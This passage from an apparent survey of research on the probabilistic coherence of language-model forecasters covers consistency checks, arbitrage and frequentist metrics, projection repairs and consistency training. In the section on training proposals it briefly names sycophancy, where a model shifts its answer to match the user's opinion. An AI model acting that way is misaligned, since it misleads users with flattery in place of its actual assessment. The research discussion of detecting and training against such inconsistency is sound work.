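Random errors of this kind can't explain the positive scores in the earlier study, because they would have made those scores too low. The studies also tested different situations. He and colleagues mostly followed a model as it reasoned without new data, while Akke and colleagues gave it new results at every step. A model's view could plausibly become more entrenched as it reasons, and the model could still give too much weight to the next result.

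The direction may change again over longer interactions. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu trained probes to predict an opponent's strategy from a model's activations while the model played a repeated game. The decoded beliefs moved further from Bayesian coherence as the game went on, and tended to change too little in response to new evidence. They also depended more heavily on the first and most recent rounds. If the opponent's strategy is fixed, Bayes' rule weights all rounds equally because their order is irrelevant.

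### Drift when a model repeats its answer

A model's probabilities can change even when it receives no outside evidence. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) told models to answer the same multiple-choice question many times, kept each answer in the context, and recorded the probability of each option before every answer. The probabilities may change within a single run because the model treats its earlier answers as information, but their average over many runs should stay constant. When Llama 3.1 8B answered questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the average shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

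Kim and colleagues tried two ways to remove the early drift. In the first, they asked the question several times in separate conversations and put those answers, which they call seed answers, into the prompt before the repetition started. The seed answers show the model how much its answers vary. In the second, they fine-tuned the model to match its probabilities for an early answer to its average probabilities a few answers later. Both methods reduced the drift, and combining them reduced it most.

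| Method, with Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 78% | 0.107 | 0.345 |
| Repeated answers | 50% | 0.127 | 0.643 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78% | 0.197 | 0.432 |
| Fine-tuned model, five seeds | 77% | 0.067 | 0.330 |

Letting the model repeat itself until its probabilities settled made its answers much less accurate. Adding five seeds restored the accuracy and reduced the drift, but calibration was worse than with no seeds. Fine-tuning with five seeds gave the best calibration on CommonsenseQA, but on TinyMMLU, a short test of academic knowledge, fine-tuning with one seed gave better calibration than with five. Reducing the drift therefore did not reliably improve calibration. The fine-tuning never uses the correct answers, so it can make a wrong belief as stable as a right one.

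## Testing for incoherence without knowing the right answers

Potash could measure each model's errors because the problems had exact answers. A forecast about 2035 has no such answer yet, and no person can reliably check a chess engine's ratings of positions if the engine plays better than any human. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed looking for contradictions instead. If several questions are logically related, their right answers must be related too, even if nobody knows what those answers are. For example, a team with a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must have at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If a model's answers break this rule, at least one of them is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

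### Chess positions, bail decisions and forecasts

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Some changes to a position can't affect the correct rating. With no pawns on the board and no castling, a rotated or mirrored position is equivalent to the original. A player with only one legal move is no better or worse off after making it. The rating should also stay about the same after the engine plays the move it rates best.

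Leela usually passed. Rotating or mirroring the board changed its rating by more than 0.5 in only 0.09% of 200,000 random positions. But some failures were severe. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move that let White force checkmate. After that move, Leela lowered Black's chance to 0%. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm that looked for bad cases found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling, so even when the failure rate on random inputs is low, random testing can miss many failures that a deliberate search would find.

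The method also works on decisions without probabilities. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again after making the suspects' criminal records better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail with the original record but granted it with a worse one.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were tested on forecasts with four checks. Each check gives a violation score from 0 to 1, and the table shows the share of scores above 0.2.

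| Check | Violation score | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation | distance of the total from 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Several wordings of one claim | largest difference between answers | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| A quantity that can only rise, or only fall, over the years | how far the forecasts are out of order | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | square root of the gap between P(A given B) × P(B) and P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

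By asking the same question four times, Fluri and colleagues estimated that random variation explained less than a fifth of the large violations. They found that GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo on every check except Bayes' rule, and they suggest that complicated checks may keep exposing errors as models improve. But the scoring also makes the Bayes check stricter. It takes the square root of the gap, so a gap of 0.04 gets a score of 0.2, whereas the sum of the probabilities of a claim and its negation has to differ from 1 by 0.2 to get the same score.

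### From one question to a scored set

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, automated the forecasting test and put all its checks on a common scale. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Collect base questions. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. All concerned events after the tested models' training data ended, and the outcomes were known by the time of the study.
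2. Generate related questions. GPT-4o writes the negation of a question, for example, or combines two questions into one about both events. Random pairs can be absurd, such as SpaceX's value given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice production, so a language model rates 2,000 possible combinations for relevance and the top 200 go into each check.
3. Verify the relation. A separate call to a language model rejects sets in which, for instance, the second question isn't really the negation of the first.
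4. Ask the forecaster each question separately and score the answers as a set.

They used ten checks.

| Check | What the probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B) if A and B mean the same thing |
| Consequence | P(A) is at most P(B) if A implies B |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) |
| And | P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 and at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B) |
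| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B) and at most their sum |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) |

The last check is the law of total probability, which Potash used to compare direct answers with their parts.

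### The arbitrage and frequentist metrics

Few forecasters are perfectly coherent, so a useful test has to measure how large a violation is. A bettor who could trade unlimited amounts at fixed prices could make an unlimited profit from any violation, however small. Paleka and colleagues avoid this problem by imagining a market maker who changes the price as people trade. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p to r gains log r − log p if the claim is true, and log(1 − r) − log(1 − p) if it is false. The arbitrage metric is the largest total gain that a trader can guarantee by moving the forecaster's prices.

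If the forecaster gives p to A and q to not-A, the metric is

V = −2 log [√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

When p and q add up to 1, the expression in brackets is p + (1 − p) = 1, so V is 0. When p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, the two square roots are √0.20 = 0.447 and √0.30 = 0.548, which add up to 0.995, so V is about 0.01. The trader makes this profit by moving the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55, whether or not A is true. Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as a failure if V is at least 0.01.

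Their second measure, the frequentist metric, compares a violation with sampling error. Imagine a forecaster who simulates the future n times and reports how often each event happens. The variance of each reported probability is then p(1 − p)/n, so small discrepancies are to be expected. For a claim and its negation, the metric is

|p + q − 1| / √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)),

with a small constant added so that it never divides by zero. The value for 0.5 and 0.6 is 0.14. The threshold is 0.129, which is 2.58 standard deviations for a forecaster who runs 400 simulations. That number of simulations only sets how strict the test is. It is not an estimate of how much any model's answers actually vary.

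### Do more consistent models forecast better?

Because the outcomes were known, Paleka and colleagues could compare each forecaster's consistency with its Brier score. The table gives the correlations for the arbitrage metric. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The last two columns show how often OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed each check.

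| Check | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions | o1-mini failures, market | o1-mini failures, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% | 18% |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% | 57% |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% | 23% |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% | 48% |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% | 63% |
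| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% | 66% |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% | 54% |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% | 45% |
| All checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 | | |

The two conditional checks predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, but the negation check did on only one. This may be partly because some checks are easy to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks, but fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

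These correlations come from at most 14 forecasters, some of which were the same model with different prompts. With so few, a correlation of −0.36 could easily be due to chance. The correlations also depend on the metric. On the market questions, the correlation for expected evidence is 0.20 with the arbitrage metric but 0.77 with the frequentist one.

Better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined arbitrage metric correlated only slightly more strongly. The combined frequentist metric correlated clearly more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66, so consistency probably adds some information beyond general ability.

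All the forecasters used models from 2024, but a newer system has failed similar checks. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 with web search. Its probabilities for a claim and its negation should have added up to 1, but the mean squared error of the totals was 0.047, equivalent to every total being off by 0.22. For sets of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must happen, the error was 0.224, equivalent to every total being off by 0.47. Some of this error may come from the searches, since the system researched each question separately and could have found different articles for a claim and its negation.

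### The Dutch book as a linear program

Each of the ten checks tests one kind of relation among a few answers. Andrews and Sarkar instead compute the largest Dutch book against all the answers at once, which covers every relation among them. Suppose a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to a list of events. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in world j, and 0 if it doesn't. A bettor chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, which is positive to buy tickets and negative to sell them. The arbitrage profit is

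max (over stakes with Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1) min (over worlds j) Σ (over events i) bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ).

The sum is the bettor's gain in one world, the minimum is the gain in the bettor's worst world, and the maximum is the largest worst-case gain the bettor can get by choosing the stakes. Prices are fixed here, so the limit on the total stake keeps the profit finite. A linear program can compute this value by maximizing a number g, subject to the bettor gaining at least g in every world.

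The same profit also equals the smallest distance d for which someone could make all the probabilities coherent by changing each by at most d. To see why the profit can't exceed d, take a coherent set of probabilities within d of the stated ones, and average the bettor's gain over the distribution that produces it. This average is the sum of each stake times the change in that event's probability, so it is at most d when the stakes total 1. The bettor's gain in the worst world can't exceed this average. The minimax theorem shows that the bettor can guarantee d. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, notes that the equality between profit and distance was already known, and cites work from 2002 and 2015.

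The especially bad draw from the first section, with 0.4000 and 0.3833 for the two parts of a range and 0.8167 for the whole, illustrates the result. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each part and sells a third of a ticket on the whole. The payouts cancel in every world, because the whole range pays exactly when one of its parts does, so the bettor keeps (0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833)/3 = 0.0111. Changing each answer by that same amount makes the three coherent. Adding 0.0111 to each part gives 0.4111 and 0.3944, and subtracting it from the whole gives 0.8056, which equals their sum apart from rounding.

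### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar chose 50 trading days from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each day. For each stock, they showed a model the last 60 daily returns without naming the company and asked about the next day's return. Three cutoffs, at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations, divide the possible returns into four ranges. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as a return above 1 standard deviation or a return outside the middle two ranges. They asked the model about each event in a separate session.

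The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The higher figure means that making Mistral's answers coherent required changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points on a typical stock-day. Rounding can't explain even the lowest figure, because the models gave four decimal places, which limits the profit from rounding to 0.00005.

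Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. Among the 105 possible pairs of the 15 models, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 101 pairs for profit but only 32 for the Brier score. Similar Brier scores are expected for stock returns, because the next day's return is mostly unpredictable and even an excellent forecaster can't do much better than one who only knows how often each range usually occurs. Chance in the outcomes also makes differences between Brier scores harder to detect, but it doesn't affect profit, which is calculated without using outcomes.

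The two rankings still mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Part of this agreement is unavoidable because incoherence adds squared error. Moving Mistral's answers to the nearest coherent set would lower its Brier score by at least about 0.003 whatever the stocks did, and all 15 models' scores fall within 0.019 of each other. Memory may also have improved accuracy, since some of the models' training data extends past the dates of the test. The correlation also comes from one narrow subject, so it is weak evidence that coherence would rank models correctly on subjects such as elections or medicine.

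GPT-OSS-120B scored best, ahead of newer closed models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Every model used its provider's default reasoning setting, so the ranking reflects those settings as well as the models.

The method also works long before anyone knows the outcome. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about one-day returns two, five and ten years ahead, the average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, about four times the average for next-day returns.

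### What makes the profit rise or fall

Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B to find out what affects coherence. They first added questions that linked two events, such as whether stock A would land in one range and stock B in another. For two stocks on the same day, adding 16 such questions raised the average profit by 0.0024. This increase is hard to interpret by itself, because adding questions can never lower the profit, since a bettor can always ignore them and make the same bets as before.

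A second comparison used eight events in every set, consisting of the four ranges for stock A and four joint events. In the linked sets, the joint events split one of stock A's ranges into four parts, according to where stock B's return fell, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. In the dispersed sets, each joint event belonged to a different range, so their probabilities did not have to add up in this way. The profit was higher by 0.0010 for the linked sets, and by 0.0021 in a similar comparison of two days. Closer logical connections therefore made the answers less coherent even when the number of questions stayed the same.

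Irrelevant notes had a larger effect, raising the profit by as much as a factor of ten. The largest increases came from notes that the user's gut feeling was a probability of around 70% and that the user felt optimistic. Mentioning that the user had drunk coffee that morning, or that a phone battery was at 70%, also made the answers significantly less coherent. A small shift toward one number is enough to cause this. If the coherent answers for an event and its complement are 0.30 and 0.70, moving each a tenth of the way toward 0.70 gives 0.34 and 0.70. The guaranteed profit from that pair is 0.02, ten times the model's usual average.

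Relevant information didn't always help either. Telling the model how many of the 60 returns fell in each range made it more coherent, but telling it to count them itself made it much less coherent, perhaps because it counted differently in different sessions. Adding a news headline about the company also increased the profit considerably.

Averaging up to five answers to each question lowered the profit only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical all five times. Asking about an event and its complement together lowered it more. When the model saw all 14 questions at once, the profit fell almost to what rounding would produce. As with GPT-5's answers about the 2020 election, a test that shows related questions together can make a model look more coherent than it will be for users who ask them in separate conversations.

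### How large is a large violation?

Which violations count as serious can depend on the method. The table compares four pairs of answers. The first score is the one Fluri and colleagues used for negation. The second is Andrews and Sarkar's profit, which is always half the first for a claim and its negation.

| P(A), P(not A) | Distance of the total from 1 | Arbitrage profit, fixed prices | Arbitrage metric, moving prices | Frequentist metric |
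|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.50, 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.14 |
| 0.60, 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.041 | 0.29 |
| 0.89, 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.30 |

The first two scores are linear, so they treat (0.50, 0.60) and (0.89, 0.01) as equally bad. The other two rate the second pair as far worse. In that pair, the forecaster gives not-A a probability of 1%, but the answer about A implies 11%. If A is "the dam will hold", this difference could change what an engineer does, whereas the difference between 50% and 60% often matters less. A logarithmic scale is therefore better for rare but serious events, but it makes the score depend heavily on answers near 0 and 1. A model that gives probability 1 to both a claim and its negation gets an infinite score, and one such pair makes the average infinite.

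The thresholds also differ. None of the four pairs scores above 0.2 on the first scale, so Fluri and colleagues would not have counted any of them as a strong violation. Paleka and colleagues would have counted the last three as failures. GPT-4 failed 10.9% of the earlier negation checks and o1-mini failed 58% of the later ones on market questions, but this doesn't show that o1-mini was less coherent, because the later test was stricter and used different questions.

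Even two linear scores can be hard to compare. Andrews and Sarkar divide the profit by the total stake, so a discrepancy of 0.03 scores 0.015 when it involves two events and 0.01 when it involves three. Their score also reflects only the most profitable bet, so a second, unrelated violation of the same size doesn't raise it. Paleka and colleagues add up the profits from separate sets of questions, so their measure better shows how widespread the incoherence is.

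### Which questions to include

Selected checks can miss violations even among the answers they use. Suppose a model gives 0.3 to A, 0.3 to B, 0.5 to "A and B" and 0.1 to "A or B". These answers satisfy the and-or equation, since both sides are 0.6, but they are incoherent because "A and B" can't be more probable than A. The linear program would find the contradiction.

Improvement on one check may not carry over to others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question before answering, its strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and its Bayes violations from 58.8% to 68.6%. The Bayes increase is about five more failures out of 51, so it may be chance. Still, a tester who used only the negation check would have concluded that the model had become much more consistent.

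The full test requires someone to know how all the events are related and list every world, which is easy for ranges of stock returns but hard for a varied collection of news questions. The number of worlds also grows quickly, from 4 for one day of returns to 256 for four days. For questions about politics or science, a sample of smaller checks may be the only practical choice.

Both methods also need questions that an uninformative model can't easily pass. Dragonevskiy tested four small language models on negations, paraphrases, conjunctions and chains of comparisons. Qwen2.5-7B's median profit was only 0.0001, close to perfect coherence, but most of its probabilities were near 0 or 1, and a model that answers this way can satisfy many of the rules whether or not its answers are right. Its incoherence was much larger when the same claim was presented in two formats, a yes-or-no question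 in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. The guaranteed profit between the formats averaged 0.064 and was more than 0.25 for 13% of claims. A set of questions that never repeats a claim in another form would miss this incoherence.

### Errors in the questions and the readout

Even without an answer key, a tester needs to know how the questions are related. If a generated "negation" leaves out one possible outcome, a coherent forecaster will fail the check. Real questions can mislead a tester in the same way. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes a forecasting benchmark built on prediction markets, warns that markets listed under one event may not be mutually exclusive. For example, several politicians could meet the same president in one year, so the probabilities of those meetings can correctly add up to more than 1.

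Yuan and colleagues checked how often such errors got through. Claude Opus 4.7 generated related questions, and a language model judged whether the relations were correct. The judge rejected only one of 1,581 negations but 35 of 404 sets of three or more outcomes, so the more complicated relations were harder to generate. The researchers then reviewed 150 approved sets, 50 of each of three kinds, and found no errors. For any one kind, however, 50 cases without an error rule out only error rates above about 6% at 95% confidence.

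Even a small error rate in the test pairs matters when the model being tested is good. Suppose 5% of 1,000 pairs are flawed and all appear as violations, while the model truly fails 5% of the other 950. The test would then show about 98 violations, about half of them caused by flawed pairs. Andrews and Sarkar avoid this problem because the relations among their events follow from the definitions of the ranges.

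The readout can also create false violations. In one of Dragonevskiy's formats, a Cyrillic letter that labeled an answer option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the recorded answers. The usual safeguard, checking that most of the probability went to recognized answers, didn't catch this. The error was discovered because the reversed answers contradicted the model's answers in other formats, and Dragonevskiy discarded the whole first run.

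## Ways to make the numbers coherent

Asking related questions together can make a model's answers more coherent, and averaging repeated answers helps a little, but neither guarantees coherence. A program can guarantee it by adjusting the numbers after the model answers. Developers can also train a model on groups of related questions so that its answers need less adjustment.

### Normalization and projection

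Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will happen, and a forecaster gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2. The usual repair is normalization, which divides each number by the total. Another is projection, which moves the set to the nearest coherent point, here by subtracting 0.067 from each number. The last three columns give the sum of the squared errors for each possible outcome.

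| | Probabilities | First happens | Second happens | Third happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.500, 0.400, 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.900 |
| Normalized | 0.417, 0.333, 0.250 | 0.514 | 0.681 | 0.847 |
| Projected | 0.433, 0.333, 0.233 | 0.487 | 0.687 | 0.887 |

Projection lowers the error by 0.013 whichever outcome happens. Normalization lowers it by more if the second or third outcome happens, but raises it if the first one does.

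The coherent points form a flat triangle with the three worlds as its corners. Projection moves at a right angle to the triangle, so the result is closer to every corner, just as (0.5, 0.5) was closer than (0.6, 0.6) to both worlds for a claim and its negation. Normalization moves toward the point where all three numbers are 0, so it reaches the triangle at a slant. It lowers the largest number by 0.083 and the smallest by only 0.050, which hurts the forecaster when the favorite wins.

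The guarantee covers the sum of the squared errors, so the error on a single answer can still rise. If the first outcome happens, projection raises its squared error from 0.250 to 0.321, and someone who needed only that probability would have done better with the original 0.5. The total still falls because the errors on the other two outcomes drop from 0.160 to 0.111 and from 0.090 to 0.054.

Projection can spoil calibration. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) describes a forecaster who always knows whether A is true and gives it 1 or 0 accordingly, but always gives not-A 0.5. If A is true half the time, the answers to both questions are perfectly calibrated, although every pair is incoherent. Projection changes (1, 0.5) to (0.75, 0.25) and (0, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.75). This halves the total squared error, from 0.25 to 0.125, but the answers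 are no longer calibrated, because claims given 0.75 are always true and claims given 0.25 are always false. It also makes the forecasts of A, which were perfect, less accurate.

### Other distances and larger sets

Normalization also finds the nearest coherent point, but with distance measured by the generalized Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the ratios between numbers. The matching penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that happens, plus the amount by which the total exceeds 1. Normalization lowers this penalty by 0.018 whichever of the three outcomes happens. It also never turns a positive probability into 0. Projection can, as when it changes 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05 to 0.7, 0.3 and 0, which treats an unlikely outcome as impossible.

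The choice of distance also matters when someone combines several forecasters. Suppose a second forecaster gives the three outcomes 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. Averaging the two forecasts gives 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20, whether they are projected before or after averaging. Normalizing each forecast first gives 0.333, 0.479 and 0.188 instead. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) therefore pairs projection by squared distance with ordinary averages, and the Kullback–Leibler version with geometric averages, which multiply the forecasters' numbers.

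Projection also works on the many sets of claims that have no total to divide by, such as A, B and "A and B". The technique goes back to a method called coherent approximation. Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, looked for the coherent set of probabilities that best represents the expertise of a panel of experts who judge different but overlapping events. Osherson, Lane and colleagues, in *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, applied the idea to individual judges, asking college students for the chances of simple and compound weather events. No student's answers were coherent, but the procedure found coherent probabilities close to them.

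With many claims, finding the nearest coherent point can take too much computation, but a partial repair still helps. Dragonevskiy proves that projecting the answers onto any convex region that contains every world, such as the local polytope, reduces the total squared error in every world by at least the squared distance moved. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A program can therefore enforce only the rules that are practical to check and still reduce the error, unless the answers already satisfy those rules.

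Projection can lower the squared error and still reduce accuracy. When Dragonevskiy projected the answers of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a claim and its negation but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases. Suppose a model gives two paraphrases of a true claim probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. Projection changes both to 0.4, which lowers the total squared error from 0.80 to 0.72 but makes the first answer wrong, because it is now below 0.5.

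### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that repairs each answer before returning it. ArbitrageForecaster works in three steps:

1. It generates one or more questions related to the original, such as its negation.
2. It asks a language model each question separately.
3. It moves the answers to the coherent set that a bettor would choose to maximize the guaranteed profit under the arbitrage metric, and returns only the adjusted answer to the original question.

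For two wordings of the same question, the adjusted answer is the average of the two original answers in log-odds, so 0.5 and 0.6 become about 0.55.

ArbitrageForecaster's answers can still be incoherent, because each question gets its own set of related questions. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster combines the first two numbers for the original question and the last two for the paraphrase, so it returns 0.55 and 0.65. Repeating the process on its own output can bring the answers closer together, but the cost grows quickly. With all ten checks, each question takes 49 calls to a model, and four levels of repetition would cost about $2,500 per question even with the inexpensive GPT-4o mini.

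Paleka and colleagues therefore tested only a few versions, all based on GPT-4o mini. The table shows the average arbitrage metric on news questions after four rounds of repair. Lower is better.

| Check | No repair | Negation repair | Paraphrase repair | Both | Expected-evidence repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
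| Expected evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Conditional | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| Average of all ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Each version improved on the checks it was built for. But the negation repair more than doubled the average violation on the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate. The expected-evidence repair reduced the average violation on every check and slightly improved the Brier score. Even so, the share of negation pairs that failed rose from 43% to 53%, so the repair seems to have replaced some large violations with a greater number of small ones. Overall, the versions showed no reliable improvement in accuracy or on checks they didn't target.

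Fixing a violation of one rule can break another. Suppose a model gives 0.2 to A, 0.2 to B and 0.1 to "A and B", which is coherent. It also gives 0.8 to not-A and to not-B, but it gives 0.5 instead of 0.9 to "not both A and B", which is harder to judge. The negation repair leaves A and B at 0.2 each but raises "A and B" to 0.25, which is more than either.

The accuracy theorem doesn't rule out such losses, because it guarantees a lower total penalty over the original question and its related questions together, and ArbitrageForecaster returns the answer to only one of them.

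### Proposals for training on related questions

Ordinary training scores each of a model's answers separately, so it doesn't directly penalize contradictions between them. Dragonevskiy proves that even a perfect predictor of text can be incoherent for this reason. Suppose half of all authors say that a claim is true and write formally 80% of the time, while the other half say it is false and write formally 20% of the time. A perfect predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after a casual one. If a ticket pays 1 when the claim is true, a bettor can buy one at 0.2, sell one at 0.8 and keep 0.6 whether or not the claim is true. Style is evidence about the author of a text, but a user who happens to ask casually has given no evidence about the claim, and more text of the same kind wouldn't teach the model the difference.

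Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue at a leading machine-learning conference that developers should train models directly for consistency across related inputs. Their proposal is broader than probability. It also covers sycophancy, for example, in which a model changes its answer to match the user's opinion. A developer writes a function that scores a group of answers for consistency, then uses it in one of three ways:

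- Allow only models that satisfy the consistency rule exactly.
- Add a penalty for inconsistency to the usual training loss, with a weight that sets how much it matters.
- Find the consistent distribution of answers nearest to the model's own, and train the model toward it. This resembles projection, except that it changes the model instead of a single set of answers.

The paper reviews earlier methods that fit this description but trains no new model.

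Andrews more specifically proposes using the arbitrage profit as the penalty. A program can generate events with known logical relations, so the training needs no correct answers. Andrews suggests similar penalties for choices. One measures how far a model's purchases at different prices are from maximizing any single utility function, and another tests whether one set of beliefs and one utility function could explain its investments. Andrews did not train a model with any of these penalties.

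Andrews and Sarkar likewise suggest rewarding models for groups of answers, which may lead the models to reason across related events. Their suggestion is based on finding that a model became far more coherent when given related questions together, but they did not test the training.

### Training a model against a bettor

Dragonevskiy trained models with a betting penalty, which is the profit a bettor can guarantee. The bettor is "bounded", meaning it can combine only a few claims at a time. In these experiments it could bet on a claim and its negation, or on one claim in the Russian and English formats from the previous section. For the two formats, the penalty is half the difference between the model's probabilities.

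The main experiments fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on facts with known answers, with and without this penalty. A later experiment added the Brier score on claims whose truth was known. The table shows averages across runs on material not in the training data. Chain questions require combining several comparisons.

| What the training rewarded | Guaranteed profit, negation | Guaranteed profit, two formats | Accuracy on facts | Accuracy on chain questions |
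|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55% | 73% |
| Correct answers | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% | 94% |
| Correct answers, low betting profit | 0.003 | 0.043 | 79% | 70% |
| Correct answers, low Brier score | 0.118 | 0.137 | not reported | not reported |
| All three | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% | 91% |

The betting penalty nearly eliminated the profit on negations and cut the profit between formats by more than half. But without the Brier score, the models in two of the four runs learned to avoid contradictions without tracking the truth, and their accuracy on chain questions fell to chance. Some of the failed models assigned about 0.5 to everything, while others assigned extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but had little relation to the facts.

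Adding the Brier score mostly prevented this, and eight of ten runs met the target for stability. The experiment also used a smaller weight for the penalty and kept the best saved version of each run, so these changes may explain part of the improvement. Four runs with the original weight also stayed accurate, but their saved versions were chosen in the same way.

In the row without a betting penalty, training on the Brier score alone reduced the negation profit, because the training included negated claims with their correct answers. It did not reduce the profit between formats, so the reduction in that profit came from the betting penalty.

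The method didn't carry over perfectly to a larger model. With the same settings, four runs of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had almost no negation profit left, but one of them fell to 51% accuracy on facts. Four more runs, with either a smaller betting penalty or a larger weight on the Brier score, all avoided that drop in accuracy. This is encouraging, but there were too few runs to establish how well the method works at this size.

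### Coherent answers that are uninformative or wrong

These failed runs illustrate the main objection to training for coherence. A model can pass many checks by answering 0.5 to everything, or by being certain of the same falsehood however the question is worded. More generally, Kato states that if a model's answers are always coherent, no test that lacks the correct answers can detect an error in them, however large. A perfect score therefore means only that the test found no evidence of miscalibration.

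Confident errors can also make a model look coherent when it hasn't been trained for coherence. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested this on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model in a workshop paper, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. They asked the model two-step questions, such as "Who is married to the director of this film?", and then asked only the second step, with the director's name supplied. The second question is easier, so the model should be at least as confident in its answer.

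They measured confidence by asking the model for a number and by checking how often 16 sampled answers agreed. The stated numbers broke the rule on only 4.9% of questions, compared with 31.0% for the agreement rates. But on a separate set of factual questions, the stated numbers were far worse calibrated, with an error of 0.778 compared with 0.251 for the agreement rates. The stated numbers were nearly all close to 1, so they were rarely inconsistent with one another even when the answers were wrong.

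Chance variation probably accounts for a lot of the 31% figure. If a model's true agreement rate were 80% on both questions, two sets of 16 samples would break the rule about 40% of the time. But Matta and colleagues report that many of the drops in confidence were substantial, so chance may not explain all of them.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee coherence either. Matta and colleagues point out that a model could give every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, and be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing its good answers from its bad ones. They also found that common methods for reducing calibration error left the violations of probability rules unchanged. We therefore shouldn't expect training for one property to produce the other.

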